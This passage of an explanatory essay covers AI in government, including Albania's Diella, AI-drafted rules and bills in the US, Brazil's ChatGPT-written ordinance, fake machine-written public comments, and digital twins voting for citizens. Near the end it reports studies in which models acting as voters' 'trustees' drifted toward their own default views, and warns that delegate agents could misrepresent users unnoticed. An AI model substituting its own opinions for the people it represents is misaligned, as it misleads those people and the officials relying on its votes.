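In December 2025 a court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of rigging the agency's tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized, but by August 2026 nobody had been indicted, according to IntelliNews's *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). A court has since ordered the agency's former director to report to prosecutors, according to *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda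 Karçanaj appears before SPAK*.

The alleged methods matter for what Diella is supposed to do next. According to Noa.al's *Dosja e AKSHI-t* (2026), a witness said the agency's heads had chosen winners in advance and the evaluation committees followed orders. An appeal court has since advised prosecutors to investigate the witness as well. Investigators also found unfair entry criteria, manipulated price ceilings and companies that bid only to make the tenders look competitive. In some cases, the agency allegedly demanded security certificates without legal justification in order to exclude unwanted bidders.

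Kaso told WBUR that AI would help draft the terms of tenders, assess the eligibility criteria and estimate the price ceiling, drawing on earlier practice and past contracts. If the allegations are true, some of those contracts contain the tricks that the system should prevent, and it could learn to treat a requirement for an unnecessary certificate as normal. An outside auditor could also use the same software to compare each tender with similar ones elsewhere, which would make such a requirement stand out. Whether the software repeats or exposes these tricks depends on who chooses its data and instructions, and that person could still take a bribe even though the AI can't.

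A separate dispute concerns the avatar, which has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. In December 2024 she agreed to let the state use them for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She learned from television that the avatar had become a minister, and strangers now call her "Minister Diella". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Bisha is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama for €1 million in damages. The government says the claim has no basis. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case continue, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

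### Whether Diella has decided a tender

Nothing on the public record shows that Diella has evaluated or awarded a tender. Reida Kashta, head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, said in September 2026 that the project was still in development and that its staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción* takes her remarks from an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network. A year after the appointment, the network could not establish what role Diella had in tenders.

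Later in 2026, Rama still described the procurement work as something to come. He announced that a second system, Gjoni, would join Diella and focus on a range of procurement procedures. Anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand, according to *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. The government says human officials will always make the final decision.

Diella is therefore a tool with an office-holder's title. If the procurement plans go ahead as Kaso described them, it will be used to advise officials, and its effect will depend largely on whether they can reject its suggestions. After the promise of incorruptible tenders, an official who overrules the software may look corrupt even when she is right, so accepting a bad suggestion would be safer for her.

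### Rule-writing in US agencies

In the United States, agencies have used AI to work on their own regulations. Congress gives agencies the power to issue regulations, which have the force of law. An agency normally has to publish a draft, consider public comments and explain its final choice, and courts can strike down a regulation if the explanation is poor. Repealing one usually requires the same procedure.

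In July 2025 the Washington Post described a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team. The tool was meant to identify which of about 200,000 federal regulations no statute required. An internal presentation proposed eliminating half of all regulations by January 2026, but the White House said it had not approved any single plan.

According to the presentation, the tool had already been used at the housing department, where it produced decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. Those figures came from the tool's promoters, and a decision that a section should be removed does not repeal it. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had made errors and misread correct legal language.

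Even a tool that never misread a statute would have embodied a political choice because, as with the heating grant, the people who encode the rules exercise the important discretion. Statutes often tell an agency to keep something safe or fair and let the agency decide how, so they permit many regulations without requiring any particular one. Someone who tells a model to flag every regulation the law does not require has already decided to give little weight to the agency's past judgment.

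ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI on an aviation rule that it had not yet published. The department's general counsel told staff that rules needed only to be good enough. Officials would still review and sign them. But the time needed for drafting used to limit how many rules a department could produce. If a model can draft them in minutes and the department issues more rules, its reviewers will have less time to check each one unless it adds engineers and lawyers, and a mistake in an aviation rule can cause a crash.

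### The United Arab Emirates' cabinet adviser

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The system would analyse decisions as ministers discussed them and offer technical advice, but it would have no vote. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies.

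Advising a cabinet is, on paper, a more substantial role than Diella's, because the advice can affect any policy, while a chatbot that issues certificates affects only paperwork. But the announcement is evidence only of what the government intended. To show that the system has influenced decisions, the government would have to publish the system's advice alongside the decisions that followed, including cases where ministers rejected it. Cabinets rarely release such records even for human advisers.

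## AI in the drafting and scrutiny of laws

Legislatures leave a fuller public record than cabinets do, so their use of AI is easier to trace. The US Congress now uses AI at almost every stage of a bill, mostly through its staff.

### What House and Senate staff may use

The U.S. House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024 but began introducing it in September 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). By December, 150 members' offices had licences, and the House planned to offer them to every office from January 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that House staff may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

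The Senate followed in March 2026 with a memo, which 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces in full. Every Senate employee gets Copilot and one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The memo recommends Copilot for drafting, summarising, briefing papers and research. Copilot cannot search the Senate's drives or email, so it works only with what a user gives it. The Senate has not approved Claude, so aides from the two chambers may lack a common tool, as AEI's *Can Congress Use AI?* points out.

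These rules mostly concern software and data. The technical offices avoid telling staff exactly how to use a chatbot because they want each member to decide how far the office should go. But Wilson (2026) reports in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that many staff don't know what they are allowed to do. Wilson, who trains congressional staff for the non-profit POPVOX Foundation, told a House subcommittee that approving a new tool often takes more than a year because a minor update goes through the same security review as a system that handles constituents' data.

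The House has since tried to move faster. Its AI Center, which had no dedicated staff or budget in March 2026, in July opened a secure test environment where aides can build their own tools with help from technical experts. The Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026) lists programs already under way, including ones for summarising bills and following floor debates.

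### From an idea to a legal text

If a House member wants federal money to help small towns replace old fire engines, her legislative assistant can ask a chatbot how states already pay for them and get a usable outline within a minute. The Library of Congress is letting a few House staff try a program that finds bills with similar wording, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026). State lawmakers and lobbyists keep track of hundreds of bills by using AI to get transcripts of hearings from YouTube, as Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports. Often only the legislative assistant checks the AI's output. A mistake at this stage does little harm unless it survives into the bill.

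The assistant could then ask the chatbot to write the bill. Representative Ted Lieu did something similar in January 2023, when he introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written from a short prompt. But his resolution only expressed support for Congress paying attention to AI, whereas a bill that spends money has to fit into existing law. If the model writes that "municipalities" may apply, the sentence would read well but might exclude volunteer fire companies, which in many places are separate non-profits that own their engines.

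The lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, who turn members' ideas into legal text, are the people most likely to catch this. In the Congress of 2023–24 they prepared 30,494 bills, almost three times as many as members introduced. The office had 78 attorneys in 2025, and 58% of its attorneys have served less than ten years. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports these figures from testimony by the office's head, Warren Burke. Burke wrote in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes much longer to review and revise.

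There has not yet been a large, sustained increase in requests. They were 72% higher in the first 60 days of the present Congress than in the same period two years earlier, but only 5.7% higher over 13 months. The work may have grown faster than the number of requests, which doesn't reflect how long each draft takes to repair. The office mainly teaches congressional staff by drafting with them, and Burke (2025) had already testified that an excessive workload was reducing this teaching. Staff who bring a finished text from a chatbot may also skip the conversation in which a lawyer would have asked about practical details, such as who owns the fire engines.

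The lawyers also have AI tools. They are testing Copilot for tasks such as legal research, and all of them can use the Comparative Print Suite, which marks up current law to show what a bill would add or remove. More than 400 House staff and over 70 Senate staff have access to the suite's advanced version, according to the Office of the Clerk. The mark-up would show the assistant where her grant fits into current law, but it would not alert her to an applicant she had forgotten.

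### Committee, cost and amendment

After a member introduces a bill, a committee may hold hearings, question witnesses and rewrite the text. Aides can use a chatbot to prepare questions or condense written testimony, and they or the member check the result. Members also rely on the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which gives Congress neutral analysis and bill summaries but has a backlog of thousands of bills to summarize.

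CRS tried to reduce that backlog with AI. Over two years it tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Its director, Karen Donfried, gave the figure to a House committee in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Some of the models are probably well behind current ones, and CRS planned to test five more products in the following fiscal year. The figure also does not distinguish summaries that misstated the law from those that only included something irrelevant.

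Wilson objects that no AI system can meet a standard of perfect accuracy, and that any service insisting on it will pay for software it never uses. But members trust Congressional Research Service summaries because they don't have to check them, so an error in one could do more damage than the same error from a chatbot. Donfried proposes a compromise in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. AI would identify which bills are heading for a vote, and analysts would summarise those first. Meanwhile, House aides are building their own summarisers, so members may end up reading machine summaries anyway, without an analyst's review.

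The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what a bill will cost, almost always before it reaches a floor vote. Its director, Phillip Swagel, told senators he receives far more requests than the office can meet and hopes AI will help with the backlog, according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026). Swagel's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* explains that CBO buys AI platforms but is still working out its rules for them. It also says the office expected to shrink from 274 positions to about 268 during 2026.

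For the fire-engine bill, a model could write code and search old grant records quickly, but an analyst would still have to judge how many towns would have bought an engine without the money. AI also cannot replace data that CBO is not allowed to see. CBO lost access to income data on student borrowers when the Education Department started getting it from the tax authority, because tax law does not let CBO see data from that source. Analysts take responsibility for the estimate. Outsiders can check some of their methods because CBO publishes much of its code and compares past estimates with what happened.

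Members then propose amendments, sometimes hundreds to a single bill, and many colleagues will read only the summaries. In June 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna used Claude to summarise an amendment to the annual defence bill. The aide pasted in a timestamp and the words "Claude responded", which then appeared in the public record of the House Rules Committee. Luna said her staff had used Claude only for the summary, not for the amendment itself, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641*. The slip did no known harm, but whoever checked the summary missed an obvious mistake, and an error in describing the amendment would have been harder to notice.

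France's tax administration built a language model that summarises parliamentary amendments for the officials who prepare ministers' replies. The officials check the summaries. The tool helps ministries handle a large number of amendments, but it does not directly help the members who propose them.

### The floor vote and oversight

On the floor, AI mostly tracks business. Zachary Florman, communications director for Representative Laura Friedman, built a bot during recess that follows House floor action in real time. A colleague had asked for a way to know when the clerk announced the following week's bills, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). A wrong alert would be a nuisance, but anyone could correct it from the official schedule.

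AI could matter more when legislators have little time to read a bill. Party leaders sometimes release a thousand-page bill a day or two before the vote, and most members then rely on their leaders' account of it. An AI model can search the text in minutes for every clause that affects, for example, fire services. A member would still have to trust the search, since her staff would have little time to check it, but she could compare the results with her leaders' account. She would also still cast the vote herself, whereas some proposals would have software vote as she or her constituents would.

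After a bill becomes law, Congress oversees how agencies carry it out. The Congressional Research Service already uses AI to analyse public comments on regulations, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has an innovation lab. Wilson warns that most of Congress's support agencies lack the innovation offices and AI programmes that executive departments have. If an agency can use AI to produce ten thousand pages in reply to a committee's questions, the committee needs comparable tools just to find the relevant page. Staff must then confirm what the page means, and members must decide whether to press the agency. Oversight often fails at this stage for political reasons.

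### An ordinance in Brazil and a plan in the UAE

In Congress, many people handle a bill between the first draft and the vote, but an AI-written law passed much more easily in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre. In 2023 a city councillor, Ramiro Rosário, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt asking for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He presented the result to the council without saying that ChatGPT had written it. All 36 members approved it, and it took effect in November. Schneier and Sanders call it the first law written entirely by AI.

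Rosário revealed only afterwards that a model had written the text, and told the Associated Press that the council would not have put the proposal to a vote had it known. The council's president at first called it a dangerous precedent. Still, a councillor chose the aim and elected members voted on the text. Rosário said the draft included a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a stolen meter, which he had not requested. The deadline was a small policy choice that the council could have removed, but members who did not know about the model had no special reason to ask who wanted it.

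In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a much larger project than Porto Alegre's experiment, which had produced one short law that residents could rely on when their meters were stolen. The UAE cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system that would connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system would help draft new laws, track their effects and regularly suggest changes to existing ones. The government expected lawmaking to become up to 70% faster, but the announcement itself produced only the office and this forecast.

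If it worked as described, the UAE plan would nevertheless give AI a larger part in governing than it had in Porto Alegre. There, a politician had the idea for the law, whereas the UAE system would continually propose amendments and so help decide what the government should legislate about. Officials would have to judge its suggestions with few outside checks, because the Federal National Council can debate laws and recommend changes but cannot block the government.

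### Who gains from cheap drafting

Legislators have long borrowed text from interest groups. In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years, state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model texts, many written by industry groups. More than 2,100 of these bills became law. A part-time legislator with no staff has good reason to accept a ready-made bill.

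Schneier and Sanders think AI could give legislators an alternative to drafting laws with lobbyists who work for a corporate patron. They would rather a legislator turned her principles into legal language with a trustworthy AI tool that she alone controls. The benefit should be greatest in legislatures with the fewest staff. By the end of 2024, 20% of state legislative staff in the United States reported using AI and another 40% were considering it, according to Schneier and Sanders.

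Exclusive control is a hard condition to meet. Congress mostly rents its AI from companies that also lobby it, and about 90% of its AI spending goes to OpenAI, according to The Next Web. The Congressional Research Service wants a confidential system that it could train on legislative data, which would give Congress more control over the technology. Wilson advises against multiyear contracts to build custom models, because commercial models would overtake them before staff could use them. Both have a point, and the choice is partly between independence and quality.

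Lobbyists also tell legislators which clause a committee chair will accept, how a rule affects a particular factory and which members might join a coalition. Legislators still need this knowledge when they use AI to draft bills, and AI makes lobbyists' own drafting cheaper too. A trade association can now produce fifty versions of a bill, one for each state, with different wording but the same effect. Journalists found the copied bills of the 2010s by comparing texts, which works poorly once a model has rewritten every sentence.

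Party organisations can benefit as well. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts with help from its "Byrd Bot". The plan was for a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority but, under the Byrd Rule, may contain only provisions that affect the budget. The bot searches documents and drafts text meant to satisfy that rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The Senate's parliamentarian still advises whether a provision complies. But a group with a good tool can anticipate her objections and try many wordings, while a member outside the group may have only a general chatbot.

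AI can help both legislators and the executive draft laws faster, but the executive has more specialists to correct the result. Faster drafting therefore seems most useful to organisations that already have expertise, with understaffed legislators as the main exception. It does not create more time for debate and votes. Fewer than 300 of the 10,564 bills that members introduced in 2023–24 became law. If AI doubled the number of respectable bills, the party leaders who choose which ones reach a vote would probably gain more influence than the members who wrote them.

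### Detailed statutes after Loper Bright

AI could strengthen Congress by letting it decide matters that it now leaves to agencies. Suppose a law offers fire-engine grants to "small towns" without defining them, so the agency in charge sets the limit at 10,000 residents, and a town of 12,000 sues.

Under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* ruling of 1984, a court would have accepted the agency's definition if the statute was ambiguous and the definition reasonable. The Supreme Court overturned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may consider the agency's view but need not defer to it. Ambiguous wording therefore now gives less power to the agency and more to the judge.

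Congress can keep the decision away from the judge in two ways. It can explicitly authorise the agency to set the limit, within the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to hand over its legislative power. Or it can write the figure into the law, along with rules for seasonal populations, towns that share an engine and volunteer companies. Expert staff need a long time to draft such detailed rules. A model could list the cases a draft fails to cover and propose wording for each. For this reason, Schneier and Sanders argued elsewhere that AI would lead to more complex laws and could move power from the executive back to Congress.

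There is some demand for this kind of help. In 2026, BPC Action, the lobbying arm of a bipartisan think tank, asked the Senate for more money for its drafting lawyers and for the Congressional Research Service to update its research on the conventions judges use to interpret statutes. Both requests imply that detailed drafting needs more legal skill. A model's list of cases would add to what the lawyers must review.

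Better drafting would do little about other obstacles to detailed statutes. Agencies know more than Congress about which engines break down and what they cost. Members also leave phrases vague on purpose, because they can agree on "small towns" but not on a number. Details can also become outdated. A federal benefit for poor elderly and disabled people generally excludes a single person with more than $2,000 in countable assets. That limit has not changed since 1989, because Congress wrote it into the law without an adjustment for inflation. AI could easily flag such a figure, but Congress would have to vote again to change it. Detailed statutes would shift power to Congress only if Congress also revised them more often.

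### Letters without writers

A legislature also needs to know what people want, and mail is one of the easiest ways to find out. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,100 state legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, an early language model. Offices answered the machine-written emails only slightly less often, by under two percentage points. A reply shows only that someone thought the email deserved an answer, not that the office believed it. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so the difference has probably shrunk.

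Public comments on regulations have the same weakness. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for the poor, more than half of the 1,810 the government received. He later withdrew them. People he asked to tell the fakes from real comments did no better than chance.

Public comments and letters to lawmakers can be faked on a mass scale without a language model. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments submitted in 2017 on the repeal of net neutrality rules were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them using simple software and invented names. A campaign paid for by broadband companies also sent Congress about half a million fake letters. Many of the fake messages repeated the same phrases, which helped investigators group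 them. A language model can give each letter its own spelling mistakes and family story, which would make them harder to group.

In 2025, an air-quality agency in Southern California received more than 20,000 comments against proposed limits on gas heaters, sent through a company that offers AI-assisted campaigning. The Los Angeles Times reported that when the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not sent comments. The board rejected the limits seven to five. Three denials don't show how many comments were false, and members may have had other reasons for their votes. But the vote was close, and the board could not be sure what residents thought.

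An AI-written letter can still be sincere. A firefighter who writes poorly may use a chatbot to explain why his town needs a fire engine, which leaves his representative better informed. But AI has made letters a weaker sign of effort. Five hundred separate letters about fire engines used to suggest that several hundred people cared enough to spend half an hour each. Now one campaigner can produce that many in an afternoon, and the representative's office may be unable to tell the difference.

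Offices can respond by checking addresses, ignoring volume and looking for facts they didn't know. This is already the better practice in rule-making, because comments do not count as votes. But legislators do care about numbers, and if they stop trusting email, they will probably rely more on town meetings, telephone calls and people they already know. Those are harder to fake, but they favour constituents with free time, confidence or a lobbyist. Congress could commission proper opinion surveys for large questions, though hardly for every amendment.

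### Staff work and the institution

So far, AI in Congress has mostly done staff work. It has changed how aides search, summarise and draft, but members have kept their powers, and a lawyer, analyst or parliamentarian still reviews most machine-written text before it can become law. AI's effect on mail to Congress extends beyond staff work, because it can weaken representation even if no member uses a chatbot. More detailed statutes would also change the balance of power between Congress, agencies and courts, but there is little evidence yet that AI has produced them.

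Checks on legislation could weaken even if the rules stayed the same. Faster drafting would strain the legislative counsel's lawyers, as it would the transportation department's reviewers. Members already vote on amendments they know only from a summary of a few lines. If AI wrote both the amendment and its summary, and nobody had time to compare the two, members would be approving the amendment in name only.

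## AI that votes in place of citizens or representatives

Members of Congress vote on many bills they have no time to read, and their mail has become a poor guide to what constituents want. Software that predicted how each citizen would vote on each bill could help with both problems. *Augmented Democracy*, in which César Hidalgo of the Center for Collective Learning answers questions about a talk he gave in 2018, proposes that every citizen have a software delegate of this kind.

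### A software delegate for each citizen

Hidalgo thinks direct democracy has failed so far because people lack time and attention, not technology. Madrid let its residents decide how to spend €30 million, and only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean project that invites citizens to vote on bills before the senate gets only a few thousand votes per bill.

A digital twin is a model built to predict how one person would answer or vote. In Hidalgo's design, the twin's owner fills in questionnaires and may add data she already produces, such as what she reads or buys. The twin uses this information and the text of a bill to predict her vote, and she corrects it when it is wrong. She chooses the prediction algorithm from an open market and can switch at any time. Her data stay in a store she controls, so no single company holds everyone's data.

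The design allows many degrees of delegation. If every twin simply copied the vote of its owner's representative, the result would be today's system. At the other extreme, the twins would settle most questions themselves. Hidalgo wants only unofficial, nonbinding trials, in which a newspaper might publish how a "congress of avatars" would vote on a gun law. Twins used this way would serve as an opinion poll cheap enough to run on every amendment.

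*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) goes further, suggesting that AI systems could represent people in lawmaking and make them less dependent on elected lawmakers. It expresses reservations about replacing human participation completely. The case for this step depends heavily on how accurate AI twins are, because an error in a binding vote can change the law and so do more harm than one in a newspaper's experiment.

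### Building a twin and scoring it

The simplest twin is a language model given a person's age, sex, education and politics and told to answer as that person would. Developers can add survey answers, past votes or an interview transcript. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on such data. To score a twin, researchers ask the twin and the person the same new questions and count how often their answers match. That count means little without a baseline, because random guesses would match about half the answers to yes-or-no questions.

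Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea on Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising state companies. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from demographic details alone, including political orientation. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and the next best 70.4%.

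The researchers also compared the models with a harder baseline than a coin flip, a "bundle rule" that assumes people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers had chosen one of Lula's proposals over a rival's, for example, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices, against 71% for the rule. The models also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate with 65% to 77% accuracy. The rule can't predict those choices, so the models' predictions must have reflected more than voters' political labels.

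The models also helped to estimate what the whole group wanted. A random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added less, between 7 and 10 percentage points. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without a degree. Some predictions changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

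In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave their model much more information. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers put each person's whole transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, into the model's instructions and asked it to imitate that person. The model then answered 177 questions as each person would, taken from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

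The twins matched 68.9% of their owners' answers. When the owners retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81.3% of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported the ratio, 85%, as the twins' accuracy. Twins given only basic demographics scored 71% on the same scale.

A late-2026 revision of the paper repeats the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model. Twins built from interviews matched 69.4% of answers, hardly more than before, although the two versions may not have scored exactly the same questions. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The information a twin has about its owner seems to limit its accuracy more than the quality of the model does.

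### Tests against simpler baselines

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report a much less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes, ranging from sharing misinformation to buying luxury goods. Their accuracy score measures how close the twin's answer came to the person's, so a twin that gives 6 on a seven-point scale when the person gives 5 scores 0.83.

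The twins scored 0.748 on average. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 questions helped somewhat more in telling people apart. The correlation between twins' and owners' answers was 0.20 with all the data and 0.145 with demographics alone, where 1 would mean the twins tracked the differences between people perfectly. Correlations were lower on political questions, and accuracy was lower for people with less education or income and for those with strong political views. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

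Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in twins' answers. The answers vary too little from one twin to another, rely on demographic stereotypes, match some groups better than others, favour certain opinions, and follow textbook reasoning more closely than people's answers do. The twins' answers were, for instance, more favourable than those of the people they model to paying taxes for other people's healthcare and to hiring by algorithm. A legislature that relied on these answers would see an electorate more uniform, better informed and fonder of technology than the real one.

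In their revision, Park and colleagues test whether richer data correct these faults. Twins built only from demographics agreed with a generic model 75% of the time and with their owners only 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys combined agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with their owners 73%. The richer data typically removed about half of each distortion. One distortion that matters for politics is that twins are more ideologically consistent than their owners. On average, people's attitudes correlated with their ideology at 0.26, compared with 0.57 for the demographic twins and 0.38 for the richer twins. Even with the richer data, a conservative who supports trade unions could have a twin that does not.

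The results of the two studies differ partly because the researchers tested different things. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from material that included other attitudes, while Peng and colleagues put people in unfamiliar situations. A twin may therefore vote well on abortion or gun control, which its owner has probably discussed, but poorly on a water rights dispute that is new to both. Much of a legislature's work involves unfamiliar questions like that one.

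### How equally accurate twins can reach opposite results

High accuracy doesn't guarantee the right result. Suppose 1,001 citizens let their AI twins vote on a bill that 52% of them favour, and the twins are right 80% of the time for supporters and opponents alike. Correct predictions for supporters produce yes votes equal to 41.6% of the total (80% of 52%), and mistakes about opponents add another 9.6% (20% of 48%). The expected result is 51.2% in favour rather than 52%.

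On average, the mistakes shrink the bill's lead but don't reverse it. With so few voters, chance can still reverse it, and the bill passes about 83% of the time. With 10,001 voters and equally accurate twins, it passes about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose the twins are right for 75% of supporters and 85% of opponents. Their overall accuracy is still about 80%. But correct yes votes now make up 39% of the total and mistaken ones only 7.2%, so the expected result is 46.2% and a bill that most people want almost always fails. In general, if a share *p* of voters favour a bill, and the twins are right for a share *a* of supporters and a share *b* of opponents, the expected yes vote is

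*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

The number of voters does not appear in this formula. Random errors fall on both sides and largely cancel out, but when the twins share a bias, a larger electorate makes the wrong outcome more certain because it brings the actual result closer to the expected one. To trust the result, a legislature would need to know *a* and *b* separately, and they may differ from bill to bill.

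Tests on real elections show that twins do make lopsided errors. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how Americans said they had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The 2020 survey supplied 5,141 voters, each described by race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The models predicted close to 85% of individual votes correctly, but for some groups the predicted Democratic share was wrong by ten percentage points or more.

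Changing the voter information given to the models helped more than telling them to be fair, which could double the error for a group. When Qi and colleagues left out gender, the largest error for a gender group fell by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, which suggests that the models had exaggerated the difference between men and women. Leaving out race instead raised the average group error by more than 40%. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer did not help, because a mistake the model makes every time is also the majority answer.

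*General Decision Models* (2026) describes a much larger simulation with the same problem, using about 330,000 simulated voters in the 2024 US presidential election. In the run that used only demographic data, every state the simulation got wrong was one that Donald Trump won but the simulation gave to Kamala Harris. Each state had thousands of simulated voters, so chance is unlikely to explain why the errors all went one way.

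Models built to predict whole populations do somewhat better than crude baselines. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a small model that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. On questions held back from its training, it put about 4.5% of answers in the wrong category, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model using demographics and 5.6% for using the national figure. These gains are useful for market research but would not settle a vote of 52% to 48%.

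The usual remedy is to ask a sample of real people, measure how far their twins are off, and correct the total. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) discusses this approach. In the example above, a large enough sample would reveal the missing 5.8 points. But with twins like those, the simplest form of the correction would need only about a fifth fewer interviews than an ordinary poll of equal precision. It also corrects only the total, without showing whose twin voted wrongly, so it suits a poll better than a binding vote.

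### Predicting a vote and representing a voter

All these tests treat what a person said on one occasion as the right answer. Yet the people in the study by Park and colleagues changed almost a fifth of their answers within two weeks. Some had probably answered carelessly, but others may have reconsidered, and democracies hold debates before votes partly to make people do that. A twin built in January has no data on how its owner will react to a scandal in June. Hidalgo asks whether recorded preferences should expire. They probably should, but renewing them often would take up the attention the twin was supposed to save.

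Checking the twin also takes time. A twin that is right 80% of the time would vote wrongly on 100 of 500 bills, and its owner would have to study all 500 to find out which. *Habermolt* (2026), a study of AI agents that deliberate on behalf of their users, warns that agents could misrepresent people without anyone noticing while participation appeared broad. If most owners never checked, their consent would be meaningless because they would not know what they had approved.

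Perhaps a representative should not copy voters' opinions. Political theorists call a representative who votes as constituents would a delegate, and one who uses her own judgment of their interests a trustee. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, telling the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested four language models in both roles with 100 invented American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off each voter would be in the short and long run under each outcome, and chose the better option.

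Support for more immigration averaged 59% when the models acted as delegates, but 92% when they acted as trustees and gave most weight to the long term. Support for limits on carbon emissions, on which experts largely agree, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On disputed questions, models acting as trustees moved towards their default views, meaning the opinions they gave when not asked to represent anyone. Claude Sonnet's agreement with its default views, for example, rose from 57% to 72%. The positions that the models took for Republican and low-income voters shifted most.

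Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but show more bias on disputed ones. Their experiment supports the second claim more strongly than the first. The models' default views matched the expert consensus on every settled question, so the trustees may have been drifting towards the models' opinions there too, and those opinions happened to be right. Burke's voters could also remove him if they disliked his judgment, and he withdrew from the 1780 election in Bristol when he faced defeat.

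Representatives also bargain: a member may vote for a farm bill she dislikes in return for a hospital in her district. To do the same, a twin would have to predict what its owner would give up for the hospital, which the owner may never have considered. Hidalgo replies that compromise would still happen, because a bill with 30% of the twins in favour, 25% against and 45% abstaining would go back for rewriting until it had enough support. In that process, the twins' votes would serve as a poll, and politicians would still do the bargaining.

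Personal twins could also concentrate power. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) considers liquid democracy, in which voters can pass their votes to someone they trust, who may pass them on again. It warns that if people could choose an AI agent, one capable agent might collect many people's votes. Giving everyone a separate twin avoids this in theory, but if most twins ran on the same model, one update by its supplier could change millions of votes at once. Hidalgo's market of algorithms would protect against this only if the competing algorithms didn't depend on the same few models.

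### Simulated parties and AI candidates

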